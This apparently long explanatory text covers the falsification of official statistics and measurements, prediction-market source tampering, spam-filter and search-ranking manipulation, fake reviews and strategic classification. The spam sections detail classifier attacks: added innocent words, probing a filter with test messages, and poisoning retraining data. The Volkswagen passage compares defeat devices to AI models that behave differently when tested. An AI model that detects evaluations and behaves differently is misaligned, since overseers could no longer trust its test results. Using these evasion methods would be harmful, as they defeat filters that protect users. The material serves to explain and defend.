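Neither outside marking nor an audit would have stopped surgeons from turning frail patients away, because every published death rate could still be accurate. A better defence is to count patients the hospital can't choose, and Pennsylvania later published results for all heart-attack patients. The household crime survey similarly avoids relying on police records by asking victims. But a national survey reaches too few people to assess a single police station, so anyone judging one still has to rely largely on its own records.

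## How have official statistics and physical measurements been falsified, and how was it found out?

Governments publish many of the figures that voters, lenders and investors use to judge them, such as the inflation rate and the budget deficit. Few people can repeat the work of a national statistics office, so a false figure may go uncorrected for years. Outsiders have usually exposed false figures by measuring the same thing independently.

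### Prices on supermarket websites

Argentina's government took control of the country's consumer price index in early 2007, when it replaced the official who ran the index. The government had already tried to find out which shops the statistics office collected prices from, according to the economist Alberto Cavallo's slides, *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021). Statistics offices keep the names of these shops secret because anyone who knows them can press the shops to hold down their prices, and the index will then miss price rises elsewhere.

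The government had money at stake as well as its reputation, because part of its debt grew with the official index. Between 2007 and 2011 the index rose by an average of 8.5 per cent a year, so an indexed debt of 100 pesos would have grown to 139 pesos in four years. At the 20.1 per cent a year that Cavallo measured, it would have grown to 208 pesos.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, collected online prices from the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. Cavallo found that the online index stayed close to the official one in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but was far from it in Argentina. If supermarket websites were a poor guide to inflation, the two indexes should have differed widely in all five countries.

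Supermarket prices could have risen somewhat faster than the official index without any falsification, because the index also covers things supermarkets don't sell, such as haircuts and bus tickets. But if supermarket goods made up, say, 40 per cent of household spending, and their prices rose by 20.1 per cent a year while the overall index rose by 8.5, the price of everything else must have risen by less than 1 per cent a year, which is hard to believe. A difference in formula is also an unlikely explanation. Cavallo's website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), published a food index that followed the statistics office's own methods from before 2007.

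In 2011 Argentina's government began fining private economists who published inflation estimates higher than the official figures. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then published an average of the economists' estimates under their own names. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina over the data in 2013, but the falsification ended only after a new government took office in December 2015.

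### The Greek deficit

Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, and each government reports its own figure to Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. *The Greek data crises* recounts that Eurostat concluded in 2004 that Greece had misreported its deficits and debts since 1997. The estimated deficit for 1999 eventually rose from 1.6 to 5.8 per cent. By January 2010 Eurostat had made ten visits to examine Greece's deficit figures and expressed five reservations about them.

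In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government raised the forecast deficit for that year from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent. The European Commission investigated, and its report, as quoted by the news site EUobserver, described "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009". The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)1* (2010) also blames weak statistical methods, and lists questions that Eurostat could not yet answer, including some about hospitals' unpaid bills. Such bills can hide a deficit, because if a hospital receives a million euros' worth of medicines and doesn't pay for them, EU rules count the million as spending straight away, but an official who adds up only the payments will leave it out.

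Nobody in Brussels had to check the 3.7 per cent figure. Eurostat examined data for past years, but none of the European Commission's services scrutinised the deficits that governments planned for the year in progress, as the Commission explains in a footnote.

Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took over Greece's statistics office in August 2010. That November, Greece's deficit figure for 2009 rose again, from 13.6 to 15.4 per cent, as the news agency MNI reported, and Eurostat accepted it. Greek prosecutors later charged Georgiou with inflating the deficit, which his accusers said had given foreign lenders an excuse to demand harsher cuts. The courts eventually cleared him of that charge. In 2017, however, a court gave him a suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. The conviction did not concern the accuracy of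 the figures, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair hearing on appeal.

The American case of August 2025 is an accusation too. President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a total of 258,000. He said the figures were rigged against him and gave no evidence. The bureau revises its estimates every month because some employers answer its survey late.

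Once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics also compares its jobs survey with tax records that cover nearly all jobs. In August 2024, under President Biden and less than three months before an election, it announced from that comparison that the economy probably had 818,000 fewer jobs than it had reported. An office trying to help Biden is unlikely to have done this. The bureau's surveys clearly contain large errors, but nobody has shown that it falsified anything.

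### City lights seen from space

Satellites record how brightly each country shines at night, and lights generally grow brighter as people produce and consume more. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil developed a way to combine these light measurements with official growth figures. They designed it for national accounts that were unreliable rather than dishonest.

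Martinez (2021), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP growth with changes in night-time lights seen from satellites. The paper estimates that the average autocracy overstates its growth by 35 per cent, so a true rate of 3 per cent would be reported as about 4. This assumes that light and output are linked in the same way everywhere. For example, if democracies typically report 3 per cent more GDP when their lights grow 10 per cent brighter, autocracies would report 4.05 per cent more for the same change in brightness.

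An earlier version, Martinez (2017), *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?*, reports that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity do not account for the result. Such differences could matter because light and output may not be linked in the same way everywhere. An autocracy that builds steelworks, for example, may grow quickly without becoming much brighter. But steelworks wouldn't explain the timing of the gap. It was larger when a government had more reason to exaggerate, as in years of low growth and before elections, and it grew after a country became ineligible for foreign aid, when looking poor no longer brought in money.

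The inflated parts of GDP fit the same explanation. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez says that autocracies exaggerate investment and government spending, which outsiders cannot check, but not trade, which their trading partners also record.

Gibson, Olivia and colleagues found in *Which Night Lights Data Should We Use in Economics, and Where?* (2021) that the older satellites, whose images Martinez used, are a poor guide to output outside cities. This noise would probably weaken the link between light and GDP most in poor rural countries, many of which are autocracies. Martinez found a stronger link in autocracies, so noise is unlikely to have produced the result, but it makes the figure of 35 per cent less certain. The figure is also an average, so it can't show that any particular government falsified its statistics.

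### A ranking and its drafts

For its yearly *Doing Business* report, the World Bank asked lawyers and other local experts how long it took to register a company, get a permit and so on, and ranked countries by the answers. Governments advertised good ranks to investors.

In June 2020, World Bank staff reported irregularities in the Doing Business rankings to the Bank's management. Reviewers could use the Bank's own drafts to compare the answers experts had given with those it had published. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired, reported in September 2021 that China had been due to fall from 78th to 85th place in the 2018 edition. The Bank's leaders were then negotiating with China and other members for more capital. Staff considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's, but instead changed several of China's answers until it was back at 78th. In the 2020 edition, changes to Saudi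 Arabia's data moved it ahead of Jordan as the most improved country.

The Bank accepted that the data were wrong and ended the report. It is less clear who was responsible. WilmerHale found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had pressured staff over China, which she denied. She had since become managing director of the IMF, whose board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

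### Automatic monitors and road tests

In China, cities used to measure their own air pollution and report it to the central government. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the pollution index was 100 or less, and the number of these days affected how superiors judged a city's leaders. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) applied a bunching test to daily reports from 2001 to 2010 and found suspicious breaks at the cut-off in about half of the cities.

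From 2013, China's central government installed monitors that sent their readings straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reports from just before and just after each station switched over. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of dust and soot, jumped by 35 per cent and stayed there. Satellite measurements of haze didn't change at those dates, so the air had not suddenly got worse. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose afterwards, which suggests that people would have taken precautions earlier if the readings had been accurate.

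An automatic air-quality monitor stops officials from editing its readings, but they can still change the air it samples. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked a station's air intake with cotton to filter out dust. The national monitoring centre noticed the odd readings, and in 2017 a court convicted the officials of damaging a computer system.

Volkswagen changed how its diesel cars behaved during emissions tests, without tampering with the sensor or the air. American regulators tested cars in a laboratory, where the wheels turn on rollers and nobody touches the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure to detect the test. It switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

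In 2013 and 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that Volkswagen diesels that passed laboratory emissions tests polluted far more on the road. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, which hoped to show Europeans how clean American diesels were. The researchers put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met the limit. Volkswagen did not admit the deception until September 2015, more than a year later, when regulators refused to approve its new models. About 11 million cars worldwide had software that reduced emissions during tests. More laboratory tests of the same kind would never have revealed the deception, and the same problem arises with AI models that behave differently when tested.

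### Bets on a single reading

A prediction market takes bets on future events and names the source it will use to settle them. This can give strangers a reason to tamper with the source that they didn't have before.

Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, settles bets on the war in Ukraine using a map by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. In mid-November 2025 it had nearly 100 open bets on the war, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). One was on whether Russia would take the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed a Russian advance there on 15 November, the bet paid out, and the advance then disappeared from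 the map.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit". It names nobody and doesn't mention betting, so the motive is still an inference from the timing. The institute now marks the map to show when staff are working on it and when the day's version is final. These markings might not have prevented the error, because the edit came at night, possibly after the day's work was over. Staff removed the edit before they started work the next morning, so a betting market that waited a day before paying out would have avoided the error.

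In Paris, the target was the official temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, which Polymarket used to settle bets on the city's highest temperature each day. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the temperature was falling when the sensor's reading jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes, and humidity plunged. The sensor had recorded a similar spike on 6 April. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, people had bet about 1.4 million dollars on those two days, and one trader made more than 21,000 dollars on the second.

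Amateur meteorologists and traders noticed the spikes, as did Ruben Hallali, who was monitoring the station because his firm certifies insurance that pays out based on its readings. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the sensor and filed a police complaint for tampering. Some people suggested that a battery-powered hairdryer had caused the spikes, but the cause was unconfirmed when Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) wrote *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that the station stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre-high fence, with no camera monitoring it.

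A hairdryer costs far less than 21,000 dollars, and tampering could do damage well beyond the bets because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, but each bet still depends on one instrument. Taking the middle value from five stations would be safer. If four show 17, 18, 18 and 19 degrees and somebody heats the fifth to 22, the middle value is still 18. A cheat would have to heat three of them to push it above 19. Kalshi, a rival market, agreed in August 2026 to settle some weather bets with data from The Weather Company, as Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*. Weather betting on Kalshi was on pace to reach 1.1 billion dollars a year. The change of supplier makes tampering harder only if more than one sensor decides the result.

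Music charts can be manipulated remotely. In *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, Gil (2026) reports that Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart around the end of June, after its US streams rose 70 per cent in a day. Caleb Davies, a trader who follows the charts closely, called it fraud and put the odds of such a jump at 1 in 77 octillion. His figure assumes that streams vary like coin tosses, but songs do sometimes take off overnight, so the odds mean little. He was still right to be suspicious, since Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams. According to VICE's *Spotify and Kalshi Under Fire for Allegedly Tampering With Spotify’s Charts*, nobody has confirmed that bettors paid for them. Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) reports that Spotify asked both prediction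 markets to take its logo off their sites.

### What a model inherits from a false series

Economists use official figures to calculate other figures, so a false one makes those wrong too. Suppose an Argentine's wage rose by 20 per cent a year for four years from 2007. An economist who adjusted it for inflation with the official index would conclude that she could buy about 50 per cent more at the end, while one who used the online index would find that she could buy no more than before.

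The errors from false growth rates also accumulate. If an economy grows by 5 per cent a year and its government always reports growth 35 per cent higher, at 6.75 per cent, the reported economy will be 39 per cent too large after 20 years. The government can't easily correct the figures, because publishing the true size of the economy in the 21st year would show a collapse that never happened.

A model fitted to such data learns the falsification along with the economics. Suppose that 10 per cent more money in circulation raises prices by 10 per cent, and that the government always reports 42 per cent of true inflation, roughly Argentina's ratio. The model will learn that prices rise by 4.2 per cent. It will forecast the official index well, and testing it on held-back years won't reveal a problem, because the government falsified those years too. Once the government starts reporting inflation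 accurately, the model's forecasts will be too low. Similarly, a model of Chinese air pollution that didn't account for the new monitors would have treated the 35 per cent jump as a real increase in pollution.

Averaging the official series with an independent one only partly corrects for falsification. For countries with poor accounts, Henderson and colleagues recommend giving roughly equal weight to official growth and to growth predicted from night-time lights. This works well when both contain unintentional errors, which partly cancel out. But if true growth and the lights-based estimate are both 4 per cent and the government reports 5.4, the average is 4.7, which still includes half the exaggeration.

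Argentina's statistics office now advises people to treat its figures for January 2007 to December 2015 with reservations. Forecasters who drop those figures lose nine years of data, including the 2008 financial crisis. They can use online prices for those years instead, but then they have to join a supermarket index to an official one that covered much more than supermarkets sell.

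## What did spam filters and web search learn from opponents who keep adapting?

Argentina's false inflation index lasted almost nine years, whereas spammers and the owners of email filters can change tactics within hours. A spammer can reword a blocked message and send it again, and the filter's owner can refit the filter on the new wording. Search engines and review sites face similar opponents but usually take longer to detect the manipulation.

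### How innocent words get spam past a filter

In the early 2000s many spam filters judged a message by its words. The most popular kind, *naive Bayes*, starts from messages that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate. It compares how often each word appears in the two piles, turns the ratio into a weight, and adds up the weights of the words in a new message:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over all words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

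P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. In this example, half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero. Logarithms are to base 2, so each extra point doubles the odds that a message is spam. The filter blocks any message that scores above 3, which means odds above 8 to 1. The weights below are invented.

| Word | Where it is more common | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| prize | 16 times as common in spam | +4 |
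| claim | 4 times as common in spam | +2 |
| click | 4 times as common in spam | +2 |
| meeting | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |
| Tuesday | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |
| agenda | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |

A simple spam filter might add up a score for each word. It gives "Click to claim your prize" a score of 8, with "to" and "your" counting as zero, and blocks the message. If the spammer adds "meeting Tuesday agenda" at the bottom, the score falls to 2 and the message gets through with the same offer. Enough innocent words can therefore cancel any amount of evidence of spam.

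### The filter and the spammer as players

At first, engineers responded to such tricks by rebuilding their filters by hand. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first systematic alternative. They treated the filter and the spammer as players in a game, each with its own gains and losses. In their main experiment, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam delivered and loses 1 for each word added, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile. The filter loses 1 point for each spam it lets through and at least 10 for each legitimate message it blocks.

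The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams, and all 481 once the spammer added words. A filter designed to account for the added words missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the other filter missed 164.

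For each incoming message, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spams that the spammer would have turned into that message. Suppose "meeting", "Tuesday" and "agenda" each appear in 1 spam in 100. By chance, all three would appear together in about one spam in a million, so the ordinary filter treats them as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. But a spammer can add all three to every message, so the new filter also counts the probability of the original spam without them.

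This filter relies heavily on the assumption that the spammer disguises every message worth disguising. If a message looks like spam that was worth disguising but has no disguise, the formula therefore rules out spam and the filter delivers it. Dalvi and colleagues report no test against a spammer who didn't disguise messages. The committed lender described earlier had a milder form of this problem when borrowers didn't respond to its rule.

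Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other. The results kept alternating between two levels, as they did for the lender whose retraining swung between two slopes. Spammers overused the most innocent words, so the next version of the filter stopped treating those words as innocent. Spammers then dropped them, and the following version treated them as innocent again.

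### What a spammer can find out by testing

The game assumes that the spammer knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied a spammer who can only send test messages and see which ones get through. They proved that this is enough to beat any filter that adds up weights for the words present in a message. Starting from one blocked and one delivered message, the spammer can find a version of the blocked message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. This takes a manageable number of tests even with a large vocabulary, although working out the whole filter might not be feasible.

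Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, then measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers on Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other was a *maximum entropy* filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both to block 10 per cent of legitimate messages, a high rate that partly reflects the volunteers' labelling mistakes.

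A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words will get a message past it. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites Lowd and Meek's finding that random or common words don't work against naive Bayes. But adding about 112 words that were frequent in news reports and rare in a public archive of spam got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter.

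A spammer who can test messages against the filter needs to add far fewer words. The spammer starts with a blocked message and a delivered one and changes them word by word until they differ by a single word, with one barely blocked and the other barely delivered. The spammer then adds dictionary words to the barely blocked message, one at a time, to see which ones get it through. With many more tests, the spammer can also find the words with the largest weights.

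| How the spammer chooses words | Test messages | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with spam | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| Testing, and taking the first good words found | 3,000–4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Testing, and searching for the best words | 62,000–69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes, but it was much easier for a spammer to beat by testing messages against it. It had given some words very large weights, which made it more accurate on ordinary mail and gave the spammer more to exploit. When the weights were shrunk with a stronger penalty, the kind used in ridge regression, the spammer had to add 60 to 100 per cent more words, though the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

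Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Adding up to 100 words to spam messages reduced the amount of spam that their two filters blocked by 63 to almost 100 per cent, depending on the filter and the word list. After they retrained the filters on 5,000 messages that included spam altered in this way, both blocked about as much as before the attack. But the spammer in this test kept using the same list of 1,000 words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words.

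### Judging the sender as well as the words

Email services also began to rely on features that were harder for spammers to change. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe how Gmail kept a running count of spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an internet address or a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign). The counts came from the filter's decisions and from users clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Gmail sent messages from sources with very bad records straight to the spam folder.

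Suppose a domain sent 100,000 messages last week and 90,000 were spam. Adding "meeting" and "agenda" to the next message doesn't improve that record. The spammer could forge the name of a respectable domain, so Gmail also used sender authentication, which checks that a message came from the domain it names. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes a reputation formula that applies to authenticated domains.

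When filters began judging email by the sender's reputation, spammers used other people's reputations, much as people with poor credit rented strangers' card histories. They opened thousands of accounts at reputable free email services and sent spam from there. The services required new users to solve a visual puzzle that was hard for computers, so spammers paid people to solve the puzzles or tricked them into it. Relying on sender reputation made spam more expensive to send, but it also led spammers to target reputable email services.

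Retraining also requires correct labels for the new spam. Suppose 1,000 people receive a new kind of spam and only 300 report it. If the filter's owner assumes that unreported mail is legitimate, the training data will contain 700 copies of the spam labelled legitimate, and retraining will make the filter worse. Taylor and colleagues used rules of thumb to choose training messages more carefully, and they used methods that can learn from data with few labels.

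An attacker can also exploit retraining. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words, so that the retrained filter associates those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. In experiments on SpamBayes, a free spam filter, the computer scientist Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter unusable. One of the two defences they tried greatly reduced the damage.

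### From repeated words to link farms

Early web search engines had the opposite weakness to spam filters. They tended to rank a page higher the more often it contained the searched words, so site owners repeated popular words many times, sometimes in white text on a white background. This practice, called *keyword stuffing*, took almost no effort because the owner of a page controls every word on it.

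Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, added evidence that mostly comes from other people. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), they treat a link as a vote for the page it points to, and give more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. The *PageRank* of a page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)].

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, so the formula divides each page's PageRank equally among its links. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. If every page links to at least one other, the average PageRank is 1.

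A page that nobody links to still has a PageRank of 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. Suppose a spammer creates a thousand such pages, each linking only to the page they want to promote. Each passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so together they add 127.5 to the promoted page's rank, when the average page has a rank of 1. An honest page of average rank with ten links passes only 0.085 through each, so the spammer's pages are worth 1,500 such links. If the promoted page links back to all thousand pages and to nothing else, its rank rises to about 460, because they pass most of the rank they receive from it back to it.

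Such a group of pages is called a *link farm*. It works because the formula gives every page a starting rank of 0.15, including pages that exist only to link to others. Page, Brin and two colleagues also described a version that gives the starting rank only to chosen pages, and expected it to be almost immune to commercial manipulation. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen developed this idea into a defence in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). People vet a small set of sites, fewer than 200 in the paper's experiment, and only those sites start with any trust. Trust then spreads along links by the same formula.

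The thousand farm pages now start with zero, and pass on 0.85 × 0 = 0. To gain anything, the spammer needs a link from a page that already has some trust. If such a page has a trust score of 20 and 40 outgoing links, one link from it adds 0.85 × 20/40 = 0.425. A good new site that no trusted page links to also scores zero.

Link spammers sought links on real sites. Many posted them in the comments under blog articles, and in 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to ignore links that a site had marked with a "nofollow" tag. Others bought links. David Segal reported in *The New York Times* in 2011 that the American department store J. C. Penney had ranked first for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" over the Christmas season, helped by links from about 2,000 pages, many on unrelated sites. The company denied arranging the links. After Google intervened manually, Penney fell within two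 hours from first to 71st in searches for one kind of luggage.

In April 2012 Google introduced Penguin, an automatic measure that lowered the ranking of sites with manipulative links. This gave people a reason to buy bad links to a competitor's site. Google responded that October with a tool that let site owners disown links. A site that cleaned up its links might have to wait for Google's next update to recover, and nearly two years passed between the updates of October 2014 and September 2016. The 2016 version ran continuously and generally ignored bad links instead of demoting the whole site, so people had much less to gain from sabotaging a rival.

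In December 2022 Google began using SpamBrain, a machine-learning system, to find bought links and cancel their effect. In March 2024 it banned buying expired domains mainly to use their old reputation to rank worthless pages. Spammers had exploited the good reputation of email services in a similar way.

### Fake reviews and the price of a hotel room

A review site depends on customers' opinions, but it often can't tell whether a reviewer was ever a customer. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier studied how much this matters by comparing reviews of the same American hotels on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could post, and on TripAdvisor, where anyone could.

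TripAdvisor and Expedia may attract different travellers, so simply comparing the two sites would not reveal fake reviews. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore also compared hotels with different incentives. The owner of a single independent hotel keeps all the profit from a fake review, while a scandal at one hotel in a chain can hurt the others. As an invented example, suppose 30 per cent of Expedia reviews give five stars for both kinds of hotel, but on TripAdvisor the share is 32 per cent for chain hotels and 37 per cent for independent ones. The 2-point rise for chain hotels could reflect a difference between the sites, but the extra 5 points for independent hotels suggest fakes. The study did find this pattern. It also found that hotels with an independent competitor nearby had more bad reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia.

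Requiring a booking raises the cost of attacking a competitor more than the cost of self-promotion. An attacker must pay for a room at the competitor's hotel. An owner who books a room in their own hotel gets most of the money back, losing only the site's commission and perhaps the income from another guest. The Expedia reviews therefore probably included some self-promotion, in which case the comparison understates it.

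In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied reviews of Boston-area restaurants on the review site Yelp and treated the roughly 16 per cent that Yelp's filter had removed as suspicious. Restaurants received more suspicious praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chain restaurants received less. Restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious criticism.

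Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so the 16 per cent figure doesn't measure how many reviews are fake. If the filter treats extreme ratings as a warning sign, it will also make fake reviews look more extreme than they are. Luca and Zervas checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting trying to buy reviews, and found similar incentives.

### The American rule on fake reviews

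Since 21 October 2024 an American rule has let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seek penalties of more than 53,000 dollars per violation for deceptive reviews. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists what it bans:

- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by company insiders who hide their connection
- company-run sites that pose as independent reviewers
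- suppressing reviews by intimidation, or hiding bad ones while implying that all are shown
- buying or selling fake followers, likes and similar signs of popularity.

Enforcement began slowly. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. By then it had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly made children taller. It accused them of rewarding customers for five-star reviews and having employees post fake ones. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it invented local repair businesses and gave them five-star reviews.

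In October 2026, the FTC accused Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail, of paying rideshare drivers to write fake reviews and, to make them convincing, photograph its paperwork in different places as if it had worked there. The FTC also sued GovAssist, a passport service, over fake reviews that month, but did not invoke its rule banning them. Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) points out that the ban covers only those who write, create, buy or sell fake reviews, and that the GovAssist complaint did not say who had done so.

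The clothing retailer Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle several allegations, some of them about deliveries and cotton. The FTC alleged that Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing words such as "comfy" but put similarly worded reviews with fewer stars through extra checks, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026). Shein admitted no liability, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping and product reviews*.

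Such screening can mislead shoppers even when every review is honest. If a dress gets 60 good reviews and 40 bad ones, and the shop hides half of the bad ones, shoppers see 75 per cent approval instead of 60. Requiring proof of purchase would not prevent this, because the displayed reviews could all come from real buyers.

### Why retraining suits email better than lending

Retraining spam filters has kept email usable. Taylor and colleagues wrote that Gmail caught the vast majority of spam and that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders. Google has since said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, though outsiders can't check the figure. Even so, the security company Kaspersky classed nearly half of the world's email traffic as spam in 2024, and filters need constant retraining just to stay as good as they are.

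This works for ordinary advertising because users report a new kind of spam within hours and each mistake wastes only a few seconds of their time. It works less well for phishing, in which a sender poses as a bank, for example, to steal a password. Taylor and colleagues noted that a phishing campaign can change its source and content every hour, and a single message that gets through can do its reader serious harm.

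Review sites can retrain their filters as often as they like, but they rarely learn for certain which reviews were fake, because shoppers can't spot a well-written fake hotel review on sight the way they can spot an unwanted advert.

A long-term lender gets feedback much more slowly than a spam filter does. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans a month and counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within two years, as Rajan and colleagues did. By the time it has full results for the first month's loans, it has made about 24,000 more. It will get some warning from early defaults, but it can't take back the loans it has already made. It also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas an email user can recover a wrongly blocked message from the spam folder. The lender therefore has much more reason than a spam filter's operator to work out how borrowers will respond before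 it announces a rule.

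## Can a predictor be trained to expect manipulation?

To plan for borrowers' responses, a lender has to predict them under a rule that nobody has used yet. Computer scientists treat this as a game in which the designer first announces a rule, and people then change their features if the better decision is worth the effort or expense. The designer chooses the rule that will work best after those changes. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, and it's the same idea as the commitment described earlier.

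Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, showed how to train a predictor to expect manipulation. Their method minimises the predictor's error after the opponent has made its best reply, and they applied it to spam filtering. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) gave the problem its usual name in *Strategic Classification*. A *classifier* is a predictor that sorts cases into groups, such as people to approve and people to refuse.

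### Raising the bar by the distance people will move

Suppose that applicants with savings of at least 10 will repay a loan and the rest will not. Approval is worth 3 to every applicant, and making savings look 1 higher costs 1.5, so an applicant will inflate their savings by up to 2. If the lender approves everyone who shows 10, people with only 8 will get loans. If it requires 12 instead, someone with 10 will add the 2 needed, but someone with 9.9 would have to spend more than approval is worth. The lender then approves everyone who will repay and no one else.

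This accuracy harms good borrowers. A woman with savings of 10.5 has to spend 2.25 on looking richer to get a loan she deserved anyway, and a man with 11 who won't pretend to be richer is refused.

As with the slope in the earlier lending example, the method fails if people shift by different amounts. If some people will add 1 and others will add 4, no bar separates the good borrowers from the bad ones.

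### When the best rule is too hard to find

With several features, the designer has to decide which combinations to accept. Accepting a combination lets in everyone who can reach it without too much effort. If the effort needed to move between combinations can follow any pattern, each combination may attract a different mix of good and bad applicants, and even 30 combinations allow more than a billion possible rules. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is *NP-hard* in general, meaning no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem.

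The problem becomes much easier if the cost of moving from features x to features y has the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)).

Hardt and colleagues call such costs *separable*. The term c₂(y) measures how hard a combination is to reach, and c₁(x) measures how far along the applicant already is. Let k be the lowest value of c₂ among the combinations the designer accepts, and g the value of approval. It is worthwhile for an applicant to get approved only if k − c₁(x) is at most g, whatever other combinations the designer accepts. The designer therefore only has to choose one number, k, and can try different values on the training data. In the savings example, c₁(x) = 1.5x and c₂(y) = 1.5y, so the bar of 12 corresponds to k = 18.

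Separable costs are a strong assumption, because they make the same combination of features the easiest target for everyone. A shopkeeper may find it easy to inflate her income and hard to hide a debt, while a clerk at a credit bureau finds the opposite, and the formula can't represent both.

### When retraining settles down

Planning ahead requires an estimate of people's costs, whereas retraining requires only new data. It is therefore useful to know when retraining is good enough. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change the thing they predict, through gaming or in any other way. A traffic forecast that sends drivers onto a different road is one example. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if

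ε < γ/β.

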